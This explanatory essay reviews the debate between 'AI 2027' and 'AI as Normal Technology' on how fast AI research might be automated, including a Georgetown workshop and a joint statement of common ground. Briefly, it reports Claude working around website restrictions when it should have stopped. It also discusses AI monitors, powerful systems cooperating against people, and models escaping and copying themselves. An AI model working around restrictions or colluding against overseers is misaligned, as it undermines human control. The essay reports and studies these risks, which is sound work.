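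Narayanan and Kapoor responded that most tasks are mundane even in a high-stakes profession. They cited an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. This is a useful correction, but it comes from a different survey and does not explain the 76 percent figure. The two figures differ so much that the surveys must have asked different questions or reached different doctors, and one doctor's impression of his colleagues cannot show which is more accurate.

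Narayanan and Kapoor also dismissed a popular chart of how quickly ChatGPT reached 100 million users. The chart compared ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and left out the following year, when ChatGPT apparently grew only to 200 million. Growth later picked up, and OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. But Narayanan and Kapoor care more about how long people use AI and what for. The AI Futures Project thought hours of use were also a poor measure, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

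Both sides could cite a study suggesting that AI tools made programmers slower. The AI Futures Project joked that if a tool with negative value could spread this fast, a useful one would spread even faster. The finding also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because it means that a profession can adopt a tool very quickly without getting more done.

The adopters that matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, governments and armed forces, while hospitals and law firms play only a small part. AI companies face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone, so they can put a new model to work at once. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in mid-2025, more than a year earlier than in the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor had left military AI out of their essay because so much about it is secret. Cotra told Narayanan that he was asking when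 AI would have changed every last job, which depends on the most cautious adopters, while she was asking where the first explosive consequences would appear. She worried most about harmful uses, since regulation would not slow them as it slows helpful ones.

Adoption statistics are a weaker test of the two views than either side suggested. When Narayanan predicted on the Limitless Podcast that 2027 would look more or less like 2025, Kokotajlo agreed. In his scenario, AI advances rapidly inside the companies in 2027 and transforms the economy only in 2028, so slow adoption before then is consistent with both views.

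Narayanan and Kokotajlo differed more clearly in their forecasts for 2030. Narayanan expected most jobs to change task by task, without large-scale replacement of workers, and he thought AI would disrupt education, art and personal relationships sooner than the economy. Kokotajlo thought there would probably be special economic zones full of automated mines, factories and chip plants, able to keep growing even without people.

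### Whether bottlenecks outlast automated research

Narayanan argues that change will be slow because removing one bottleneck exposes the next. People once expected the internet to make knowledge work ten times as productive because they could look up facts without going to the library, but looking up facts was only one step of many. Similarly, a surgeon who works twice as fast does little for a hospital if its other departments don't speed up too.

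Kokotajlo answered this separately for AI research and for the economy. For research, he and his co-authors had asked people at AI companies how much their work would slow down if they had less computing power. With the same total computing power, AI researchers that think 30 times as fast as humans have only a thirtieth as much for each day's worth of thinking. If a cut that deep would slow human researchers to a third of their normal pace, the AI researchers would still do research ten times as fast as humans. Kokotajlo's team combined the survey answers with a step-by-step estimate of where research could become more efficient, then lowered the result to be cautious, which produced the 25-fold speed that *Takeoff Forecast* gives for the superhuman AI researcher.

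He based his estimate for the economy on the Second World War, when American car factories switched to building planes. He guessed that SpaceX gets things done about five times as fast as Boeing, which suggested that the best managers are much faster than ordinary ones. Superintelligent managers might be another three to five times as fast as the best people. At that speed, a transformation on the scale of the war effort would take about a year.

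The comparison with SpaceX is weak support for this. SpaceX buys materials and machinery from an economy that moves at the ordinary speed, so its lead over Boeing does not show how fast an economy could move if every supplier had to speed up at once. The war effort did involve a whole economy, but Narayanan objected to that comparison on political grounds. He granted that things could go very differently in a country that suspended civil liberties and reorganized its economy around AI, but he saw no reason for any country to do so unless it assumed that its rivals would. He worried that *AI 2027* encouraged that assumption.

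Kokotajlo said this was his main concern about the scenario and what he was most likely to regret on his deathbed. He had published it anyway because he expected AI companies to tell the government the same story about China whether or not he did. Their disagreement about economic bottlenecks is thus partly about whether governments would help remove them.

The written round addressed a different limit, how quickly AI can learn from the world. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades. Mistakes on the road are dangerous, so developers could expand testing only a little each round. The AI Futures Project replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades reflect how inefficiently AI learned from data, which can improve.

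A reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles questioned this in the comments. To turn right, a rider first pushes the handlebars to the left, and learners do this without being told and without noticing. They may be connecting new controls to a sense of balance that evolved over a very long time. If so, most of the training came before the teenager's few months.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected a similar limit on what AI can learn about people and institutions, because societies would not let AI developers experiment on them quickly. The AI Futures Project noted that ChatGPT already had a few hundred million conversations a day, and that a more efficient learner might discover a lot from them. That would help with what people reveal in conversation, but it is hard to see how it could replace a drug trial, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples.

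The two sides said least about AI research itself, although an intelligence explosion depends on it more than on any other process. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that AI researchers crowd around popular ideas. They cited Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. More AI researchers might then produce more papers without much more progress. The AI Futures Project acknowledged the risk but saw no sign that it was slowing the field. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that automation would increase gradually, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. Their opponents expected no such moment either, but they forecast a steep increase, which they compared to the face of Mount Everest, continuous but too steep to ski down.

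### The assistant that would change Narayanan's mind

Cotra asked Narayanan what would count against his view that the outside world limits the speed of AI development. She suggested transfer learning, where AI trained mainly on games, code and simulations, which offer easy practice, turned out to be able to apply its skills to messier tasks. Narayanan agreed that this would be evidence against him, but added that the harm mistakes cause matters as much as the difficulty of getting data. In his experience, AI tools that research a subject and write a report were more useful than agents that shop online, because an error in a report does less harm than a wrong purchase.

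A reliable shopping or wedding-planning agent would convince him even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he expected the costs to fall. At the time, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make agents reliable.

Cotra then proposed something closer to a consumer product, a fairly general personal assistant that would work out of the box in 2025 or 2026 and could send emails and book flights well enough that Narayanan would want to use it. Narayanan said that would be a big shift. The obstacles he listed included unreliability, missing context, high costs and prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in an email tricks an agent into following a stranger's instructions. He said he would significantly change his assessment if developers overcame all of these within a year or two, even for one application.

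By December 2026, agents were capable enough for such errands. In November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. But that figure is for a 50% success rate on mostly software tasks, and a 50% success rate is too low for an assistant that books flights.

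Reliability had improved less clearly. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around restrictions when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. These incidents happened in tests and internal use, so they do not give a failure rate for a consumer assistant, but they are the kind of problem Narayanan had in mind. The capability he asked for had arrived on time, but it is much harder to argue that developers had overcome every obstacle on his list. He and Cotra never agreed on how to measure that, so a verdict depends largely on whether Narayanan would trust such an assistant with his email.

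Cotra got a similar answer when she asked Narayanan what he would conclude if AI companies' internal records showed AI systems leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, which is part of what Cotra described, but her scenario also included AI having authority over teams and spending.

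### Whether human performance is near a ceiling

On the Limitless Podcast, Narayanan argued that even if AI keeps improving, it may have little room to outdo people. He said that computers overtook people at chess because chess rewards calculation, but that most tasks are more like writing. People disagree about what good writing is, writers need knowledge they can get only from the real world, and there is a limit to how persuasive any text can be. He asked where a dramatic acceleration would come from if AI ends up slightly better than people at most things.

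Kokotajlo accepted that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. His definition of superintelligence requires only that AI be somewhat better than the best humans at every relevant task, and he expected even that to have a large effect. He asked Narayanan to imagine a million aliens landing on Earth, each slightly more able than the best human at everything, with a population that doubled every six months and would outnumber humanity within a few years.

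He also thought the ceilings were often far above the best human performance. He said the best plumber may be only twice as fast as a typical one, but the best scientists are orders of magnitude more productive than typical ones. If the top performers in a field were bunched closely together, he would suspect that they were near a limit, but when they are so spread out, it would be a strange coincidence if the limit lay just above the best of them.

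Narayanan and Kapoor had made two predictions that were testable in principle. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought humans already made few errors at both tasks beyond those that chance makes unavoidable.

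The AI Futures Project saw no reason to put the limit of forecasting ability at the current human level. It argued that someone writing in 1980 would have named professional pundits as the best possible forecasters, but Philip Tetlock's research then identified superforecasters, and the forecasting site Metaculus later found better ways to combine many people's predictions. It added that humans never evolved to win forecasting contests. But it conceded that forecasting was a well-chosen example and that its limit might turn out to be the current human level.

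A commenter who agreed with the AI Futures Project overall thought this argument was flawed, because athletes keep breaking records by smaller and smaller margins, as they would if they were nearing a limit. The commenter suggested arguing instead that AI's limits depend on things like how many transistors fit in a building, and are much further off than those of athletes.

Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled by the argument from evolution. They had taken human ability to mean what people can do with their tools, including AI. They agreed that better polls and training would improve forecasts, but argued that forecasting takes little computation, so a trained team with simple tools can get almost all the accuracy that the data allow.

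This makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team is allowed to use the most advanced AI, it can always match that AI by copying its answer. A fair test would have to limit the team to simple tools, as the original wording implies, or check whether the people add anything to the AI's forecast. If they add nothing, a tie between the AI and the team that uses it would support Kokotajlo.

Narayanan told Kokotajlo that most sectors have inherent limits on performance, but he made an exception for AI research, which he called "a purely computational problem." So the argument about limits does not apply to the one activity that an intelligence explosion needs to accelerate. Narayanan still had other reasons to doubt an explosion. He and Kapoor wrote in September that they were finding many more unsolved research problems on the way to recursive self-improvement than they had expected.

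### Whether capability brings power

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nobody can define intelligence well enough to place different species on a single scale, and that AI's impact depends on power, the ability to change one's environment. The AI Futures Project replied with a joke from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, who used the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human. A snake may be longer than a person but thinner, and a balloon bulkier but lighter, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The joke is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but it does not settle how much power a very intelligent system would have.

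On the Limitless Podcast, Narayanan answered that an AI system has only as much power as people permit, however capable it is. He said people can refuse to let AI own property, lobby governments or act without supervision. Kokotajlo agreed that capability and power are separable in principle. In practice, he expected a company with superintelligent AI to warn the government that China was about to deploy its own, and the government to give way.

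He described this as a prediction about politics, not technology. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about the direction of its social effects, as he acknowledged. One essay is limited evidence, but it is a reason to give his political forecasts less weight than his technical ones.

Narayanan expected the threat of lawsuits to force organizations that use AI, such as hospitals, banks and law firms, to develop ways of controlling it before they used it for anything serious. He cited the case of Air Canada, which a court ordered to cover a passenger's loss after its customer service chatbot gave the passenger wrong information. He also mentioned a new company that insured businesses against chatbots' mistakes.

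The AI Futures Project's counterexample was Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update in July 2025. Its developer briefly took it down and then restored it, and people kept asking it questions. Liability worked against Air Canada because one customer could show a financial loss, but it may be much less effective against harm that nobody can price or trace.

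Narayanan wanted to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems that might have goals of their own. Cotra doubted that this would be enough, because very powerful systems might cooperate with one another against people. The AI Futures Project considered such controls valuable while AI is close to human level, but compared relying on them later to using ordinary cybersecurity to protect email from a foreign intelligence service. Intelligence agencies secure their computers, but they also take care that their staff are loyal.

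Kokotajlo then asked Narayanan to suppose that very powerful AI arrived by the end of 2027. Narayanan said that would be a bad situation if research on control had not also sped up. Kokotajlo said he would be much more optimistic if superintelligence were 15 years away. Much of their disagreement about safety therefore comes from their disagreement about when such AI will arrive. In their September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor were more confident than Narayanan had been in conversation, writing that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem particularly hard.

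Both men also said when they would give up. Kokotajlo thought the situation would be close to hopeless once companies had superintelligent AI and were using it to influence the government. Narayanan, though the more optimistic of the two, said he would retire if national policy came to revolve around a race to AGI, even before superintelligence existed.

### Resilience or restraint

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, meaning the ability to cope with developments nobody predicted, and to reject nonproliferation, which would limit who can have powerful models. Narayanan told Cotra that if weak models spread first, people can build defenses and strengthen them as the models improve. If restrictions hold for years and then fail, he argued, the first model to spread will be a very strong one, and nobody will have had any practice at defense. He thought people should assume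 that every model can escape and copy itself.

Cotra tested this with a hypothetical trial in which AI successfully talked high school students through making smallpox. Narayanan said he would first tighten other controls, such as screening orders for the materials. When she asked what should happen to AI development in the meantime, he replied that some version of a pause might be justified if the evidence was compelling and freely available models were not already just as capable.

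She pointed out that people in that position might wish they had kept the option of restricting open models. He agreed that the option had some value but thought the case for using it early was too weak. He argued that a government that imposed heavy restrictions over speculative risks would quickly lose legitimacy, and that even SB 1047, a comparatively modest California bill, had united companies and independent scholars against it.

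Narayanan expected progress to be continuous enough to provide a warning, and said that if none came, the most likely reason would be that people had not measured the right things. Cotra feared that companies would use AI mostly to build better AI, so that its effects on everyone else would arrive late and all at once. Narayanan said he would be persuaded that some level of capability was too dangerous to develop without preparation if cyberattackers began to gain more than defenders as AI improved.

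The two sides also argued over the word "speculative," which Narayanan and Kapoor apply to risks that further research might show to be zero. In early 2025, for instance, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and better measurements later resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative in this sense, but not nuclear war. The AI Futures Project doubted that the line could be drawn. Forecasters on Metaculus disagree about nuclear war too, with a quarter of them putting the chance of one before 2050 at 16 percent or less and another quarter at 40 percent or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat the erosion of social trust by AI as a serious concern, though nobody has a precise model of how it might happen.

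The reply compared their position with that of people who played down COVID-19 in early March 2020 because a global pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. The comparison is a little unfair because plenty of feared disasters never happen, including the one behind the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which the reply itself mentioned. Even without the example, the reply is right that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent. But that principle does not settle how much a government should spend or which freedoms it should limit, which were the questions Narayanan had raised.

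The two sides largely agreed on more modest measures. In their debate, according to dkalish, Lifland and Kapoor both wanted more transparency about what models can do and a government better prepared for shocks to the labor market. They disagreed about how long people would be needed to check AI's work. Kapoor expected checking to become a lasting part of many jobs, while Lifland thought AI would soon take it over. Cotra and Narayanan both supported more openness about how AI companies use their own systems. The AI Futures Project also listed whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and international cooperation as shared policies, and called its opponents about 75 percent allies.

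### Whether a middle ground exists

Despite this overlap, Narayanan and Kapoor warned in September against looking for a position between the two texts. They argued that each is a coherent worldview with its own account of how technology changes society, and that someone who combines parts of both may contradict themselves. They added that if they were wrong, they would probably be completely wrong.

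This is right about simple averaging. Someone who hears that AI will transform the world in 2028 or around 2060, and settles on 2044, has not decided whether more capable AI can remove obstacles outside the laboratory. But the answer to that question can fall between yes and no. For example, AI might greatly speed up drug design and approval paperwork without shortening the time it takes to see whether patients recover.

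People also hold mixed positions without obvious contradiction. Many economists in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected only modest extra growth even from extremely capable AI, while Erdil and Barnett expected explosive economic growth without a research-led intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor treat their economic and safety arguments as separable. Kokotajlo told Narayanan that if automated AI research never really took off, he might come to agree with him.

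Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the economists' position is their own, and they do suggest that *AI as Normal Technology* may already be the middle ground people are looking for. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, supports this. It interprets Narayanan's comments as predicting gradual progress over several decades to something very much like AGI, able to do much of what people do, and objects that "normal" is the wrong word for such a future.

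A more practical obstacle is that only one side gives dates and probabilities. When the *AI 2027* team asked for a rival scenario for 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that such scenarios make sense only within their opponents' worldview, because the outcome depends on what people and institutions choose to do. The team had to guess, from Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with the gap between industrialization and electricity, that the pair thought a radically different world was 50 to 100 years away. Without a figure from them, nobody can say how far an intermediate forecast is from their view. By then the two teams were already drafting a list of what they agreed on, which *Asterisk* published in November.

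## The Georgetown workshop on automating AI research

That list began at a closed workshop on automating AI research. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held it over a day and a half in July 2025. CSET's interim executive director, Helen Toner, is a former OpenAI board member. She and her co-organizers brought together people from leading AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Participants met under the Chatham House rule, which lets them repeat what they hear but not say who said it.

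Toner, Beers and colleagues published the workshop's findings in *When AI Builds AI* in January 2026. The authors include Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*; Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research; and Kathleen Fisher, a former office director at the US military's research agency. They thank Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, both of whom contributed to the discussion but not to the writing. Nobody who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* is an author of the report, although the report adapts two of its diagrams from a post by Kapoor.

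In February 2026, Toner described the opening session on *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Greenblatt, Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen argued so fiercely that they carried on through the coffee break. Carlini kept asking the others to name the first event on which their predictions differed. They were surprised to find that they largely agreed about 2026 and 2027, which led to the essay in Asterisk.

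The participants first discussed how AI companies already used AI. One successful machine learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Such anecdotes are biased toward tasks that suit AI, and the report also cites the study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. But Toner and colleagues argue that AI companies can benefit more than other firms, because their staff know what the models do well and can build tools around their own work.

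### Four models of automation

Participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress toward extensive automation and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. The two groups easily talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation proceeds. Toner and colleagues describe four of these ideas as non-mathematical models.

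In the explosion model, AI does a growing share of the research. At first this might make research 20 percent more productive than with people alone. As the share grows, the gain rises to 10 times, then 100, then 1,000. Some tasks are hard to automate at first, but faster research soon overcomes those obstacles. People end up doing almost none of the research and understanding very little of it.

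The fizzle model begins the same way, with AI taking over more and more of the research. But a given amount of work yields too few discoveries to keep the improvements compounding, so AI capabilities level off fairly early. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the outcome as depending on whether the feedback loop is stronger than diminishing returns. As in Epoch's model, progress keeps speeding up only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Ho and Whitfill added an estimate for language models, which was above 1 but very uncertain, like those for computer vision and reinforcement learning. They also calculated that if computing power accounts for about two thirds of the contribution to research, and the stock of chips stays fixed, every estimate has to be divided by three, which puts them all below 1.

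The third model is named after Amdahl's law, a computer science rule about processes with several possible bottlenecks. For example, AI might write code and run experiments while people still have to think up new research programs and operate data centers. Research speeds up, but the work left to people limits how much, and they stay closely involved.

The law has a simple formula. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, then:

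overall speed = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 percent of the work ten times faster, those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same. The project then takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it can never run more than five times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed if that share runs 10 times faster | Overall speed if it runs 100 times faster | Upper limit |
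|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times | None |

Toner regards two disagreements at the workshop as the biggest. The first is whether AI will replace everything human researchers do or only most of it, which matters because the last few percent of the work make an enormous difference. The second is how soon further bottlenecks would appear if AI did replace everything.

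Both camps accept the arithmetic, and in the joint essay they agree that partial automation will leave research waiting on something else. In the explosion model, however, the automated share rises above 80 percent. If people working alone would need five years to learn how to automate the remaining fifth, they would need about 17 months at 3.6 times the normal speed, and less if they could automate some of it along the way. The fivefold limit on the speedup would then disappear. But this works only if AI speeds up the research needed to automate the rest. If the last fifth needs data that arrive slowly from outside the laboratory, faster coding may not help much.

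The 80 percent isn't fixed in the expanding pie model either, because the work itself changes. As AI takes over some tasks, researchers discover that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. In the example, they might need 10 extra days to check the AI's output. The project would then take 38 days, and people would be busy for 30 of them. It might also achieve much more than the original project, so research could still advance very rapidly under this model, with people remaining central to it.

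On the podcast, Toner compared this to the history of programming, in which people stopped using punch cards and writing low-level code but found other work to do. Narayanan made a similar argument a year after the workshop in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a keynote to machine learning researchers. He estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineering. By Amdahl's law, eliminating that third would make the work 1.5 times faster. He thought the other parts, deciding what to build and delivering something that works, were growing as AI made coding easier. He expected AI researchers, too, to spend less time building systems and more time evaluating them.

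This history is good evidence that tools create new work for people, but weaker evidence that people will always do that work. The explosion model assumes AI that can learn the new tasks, which programming languages could not do.

The four models leave out some possibilities. Toner preferred to ask how long progress takes to get going, how steep it then becomes and how high it goes before leveling off. One camp tends to expect a short wait, a steep rise and a high ceiling, while the other expects a long wait, a gradual rise and a low ceiling. She wanted more attention to mixtures, such as a steep rise to a low ceiling. By default, she expected something close to such a mixture, with progress leveling off above human ability but not incomprehensibly far above it.

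### Why evidence may not settle the dispute

The workshop's main finding was that it will be hard to tell in advance from the evidence which group is right, because each can explain why an unwelcome result is only temporary. Toner and colleagues give two examples.

In 2025, leading models struggled to operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress could take this as a sign that the models lacked general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress could blame the software that connected the models to the computer. On the second view, better software would quickly bring the models' performance on such tasks up to the level of their other abilities.

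The second example is the opposite case, in which AI can automate a growing share of research tasks. Someone who expects fast progress could argue that each newly automated task will help automate the next. Someone who expects slow progress could answer that these tasks are unusual because they are easy to describe and their results are easy to check, so rapid progress on them would only bring researchers to the next obstacle sooner.

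The second example has since become more pressing. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the critic Eryk Salvaggio reports that by May 2026 Anthropic credited its model Claude with 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software. People who expected fast progress had predicted this. But the figure is compatible with all four models, because writing 80 percent of the code is not the same as doing 80 percent of the research, and a skeptic can still say that code is unusually easy to check.

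Even so, the two views are testable, because each explanation implies a prediction. If models are clumsy with a mouse because of poor software, better software should fix the problem. If automation has covered only tasks that are easy to check, it should slow down sharply once those run out. But neither prediction has a deadline, so either side can replace a failed explanation with another. To prevent this, both sides would have to name particular tasks in advance and say when they expect AI to be able to do them.

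Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. They found that accuracy had risen dramatically, but that measures of reliability, such as whether a model that succeeds at a task once will succeed again, had risen by only 5 or 10 percentage points. Narayanan had already named unreliability as an obstacle in his 2025 conversation with Cotra, so he did not invent it to explain away later progress, though a critic could suspect skeptics of turning to reliability because they were wrong about capability.

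A harder problem is that the same data can support opposite conclusions. Whitfill and Wu fitted two formulas to data on four AI companies. With the first, they found that researchers and computing power were substitutes, so a large number of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. They then adjusted the formula because useful experiments may need to grow along with the largest models. This made researchers and computing power strong complements, so a shortage of chips would stop an intelligence explosion. More data of the same kind might not show which formula is right.

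Ho and Whitfill therefore propose randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers to measure how much a smaller budget reduces what they discover. Another experiment would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of chips matters less. But a full-scale test needs as much computing power as training a leading model, which few organizations can afford.

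The dispute is therefore slow and expensive to test, and the results may come too late to serve as a warning. The explosion model and the Amdahl's law model predict much the same thing until AI has automated most of the research. Their predictions diverge over the last tasks, and if AI automates those as well, the evidence that settles the argument could arrive at about the same time as the explosion.

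### Whether skill at AI research carries over

Participants also disagreed about what else an AI system could do if it could automate AI research. Some thought it self-evident that such a system would succeed at many other things. As Toner explained on the podcast, they reasoned that a system that is excellent at AI research could train a model for any task, perhaps after a week of gathering data. Others thought such a system would still struggle to design new biological molecules or to predict how governments would respond to one another.

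The answer depends partly on sample efficiency, which is how well an AI system learns a new task from limited data. A system that needs only a handful of examples could move into a new field almost immediately, while one that needs many thousands would have to wait for someone to collect them. In fields such as medicine or diplomacy, there may be few to collect. AI companies have plenty of data about their own research, which could make that research easier to automate than other work. They may have to collect data for other industries. OpenAI, for instance, sent engineers to work with farmers in Iowa as part of a project with the tractor manufacturer John Deere.

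The other part is serial experimentation, in which the result of one experiment determines the design of the next. Thinking faster does little to shorten this. If a problem needs 24 experiments in sequence and each takes a month, solving it takes two years, even if the researcher needs no time to think between them.

Abhi Mahajan, who works on AI for cancer treatment and appeared on the same episode of The Cognitive Revolution, gave drug safety as an example. Some poisons act in seconds, but a drug may take months or years to cause harm, and the harm can depend on the dose and the species. He knew of no real way to detect such harm except to give the drug to a living animal or person and watch. He also doubted that medicine needed more ideas, because tens of thousands of doctoral students already produced good ones that nobody could afford to test.

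Simulation and automation could shorten the wait. Developers already train many robots in simulated environments, and some materials scientists have begun to use "self-driving labs," which run physical experiments automatically. Toner and colleagues consider it unclear in how many fields these methods will work. A simulation is also useful only if it is accurate, and building an accurate one may require the slow experiments it was meant to replace.

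If AI automates its own research, it could have enormous effects outside the laboratory soon afterward, provided it learns from few examples and can avoid long sequences of experiments. Otherwise there would be a delay, which would give governments time to respond. Narayanan expects the delay to be long. In his keynote, he took seriously the possibility that a company would achieve recursive self-improvement in its laboratory, but he denied that this would automatically produce AI that could cure diseases, since clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years.

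This disagreement may be easier to test than the one about an explosion, because testing it doesn't require waiting for full automation. Toner and colleagues suggest checking whether sample efficiency improves as AI does more of the research, how well training in simulation works in practice, and whether automated data collection succeeds. Slow progress on all three would support those who expect a delay.

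### What the participants agreed on

Participants broadly agreed that something like an intelligence explosion is possible and that people should prepare for it now, though their estimates of its likelihood differed widely. Toner and colleagues are concerned about automated research in general because people would understand and control less of it and have less time to react to its results. In the worst case, progress could speed up enormously in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside it.

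Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 2 percent chance and someone who gives it 80 percent could both endorse the statement that it is possible, yet disagree about how much to spend on preparing. In keeping with this limited agreement, the measures in the report are modest. They include stronger defenses against cyberattacks, emergency plans for a sudden jump in capabilities, and preparation for upheaval in the labor market. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued for this kind of resilience on other grounds.

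Participants also agreed that better indicators of automation would be very valuable, even if people interpret them differently. For benchmarks, Toner and colleagues rank the tasks of AI research by how hard it looks to automate them.

| Rung, from lowest to highest | Examples of the work | Benchmarks the authors knew of |
|---|---|---|
| Software and hardware engineering | Writing and debugging code, managing computing clusters, designing chips | Several |
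| Conducting experiments | Setting up experiments, gathering data, analyzing results | A few |
| Ideation | Proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them | None |
| Strategy and leadership | Setting a direction, choosing priorities, coordinating many projects | None |

AI cannot fully automate research until it reaches the top of the ladder, but there may be little sign of progress on the highest rungs until shortly before then. As a partial solution, the report suggests measuring how long AI takes to move from one rung to the next. If it gets from the second rung to the third faster than it got from the first to the second, it may soon reach the fourth. This assumes that the rungs are comparable steps, which Erdil would question because he thinks some obstacles become visible only after AI has overcome earlier ones. In the expanding pie model, researchers would keep adding rungs at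 the top.

A second group of indicators covers broad abilities that AI would need for research. These are completing tasks that take people months, handling "messy" tasks with vague instructions and no clear measure of success, and learning new facts and skills while working. Only the first already had a good measure, METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time.

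The third group consists of signs from inside AI companies:

- how they divide research spending between staff, computing power and AI tools
- whether they stop hiring junior engineers
- how large and sophisticated the tasks they give to AI are, and how often people have to step in
- whether human researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work
- how far their internal models are ahead of the ones they sell
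- how quickly their training methods improve
- what their researchers say about working with AI

Unlike benchmarks, these signs reflect real use, but they tend to appear later. A company could sideline its human researchers well before its hiring changed.

Some of these indicators are much better than others at distinguishing the four models. The share of research that AI does would rise in both an explosion and a fizzle, so it cannot distinguish them, but the speed at which training methods improve could. New kinds of human work would be evidence for the expanding pie over Amdahl's law. Toner and colleagues rated three indicators as both especially valuable and feasible to collect immediately: performance on long tasks, the speed of progress in AI research, and researchers' impressions. Later work, including *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), has extended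 the list.

Most of the information in the third group is available only if companies choose to release it. They may not bother to collect it, may want to keep it from competitors, or may release only what appeals to investors. Participants generally wanted more disclosure but disagreed about whether it should be compulsory and whether the public or only the government should see it. Some with government experience warned that strict legal requirements could backfire, because companies that shared information informally might start having lawyers review everything first.

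More than a year after the workshop, the law still did not require companies to disclose the vast majority of this information, according to an August 2026 analysis by IFP, the policy institute where co-organizer Saif Khan works. IFP wanted companies to publish the technical indicators voluntarily, and Congress to require disclosure only about how companies manage risks. It also found conflicting evidence on whether AI progress had sped up. Anthropic's own benchmark results suggested that it had, but Epoch AI's independent results did not.

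In November METR published an assessment that Anthropic had commissioned. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors, so outside researchers cannot check the estimate against it.

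## The joint statement of November 2025 and what became of it

Participants in the Georgetown workshop argued for two days and found no strong disagreement about the next few years. Nicholas Carlini then wrote a first draft of what the two sides agreed on, based on conversations there and at the Curve, an AI conference. Kapoor and Narayanan, with Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland from the *AI 2027* team, rewrote the draft several times until everyone was satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

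The essay makes eleven points. Three are forecasts, two are conditional claims about strong AGI, and six are mainly about policy.

| Kind | What both teams signed | What they still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | AI will soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks | How much high scores reveal about real work |
| Forecast | In 2029 AI may still fail at everyday tasks, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived | How long the remaining flaws will last |
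| Forecast | AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | How much bigger |
| Conditional | Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Whether it stops being normal somewhat earlier |
| Conditional | Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | How strong AGI would come about |
| Policy | Nobody has solved alignment, so people should not rely on it alone | Whether other controls would work on superhuman AI |
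| Policy | Current AI must not control critical systems | Whether later AI might |
| Policy | Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test their models | None stated |
| Policy | Governments need the expertise to follow AI | None stated |
| Policy | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None stated |
| Policy | A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Whether an explosion is likely |

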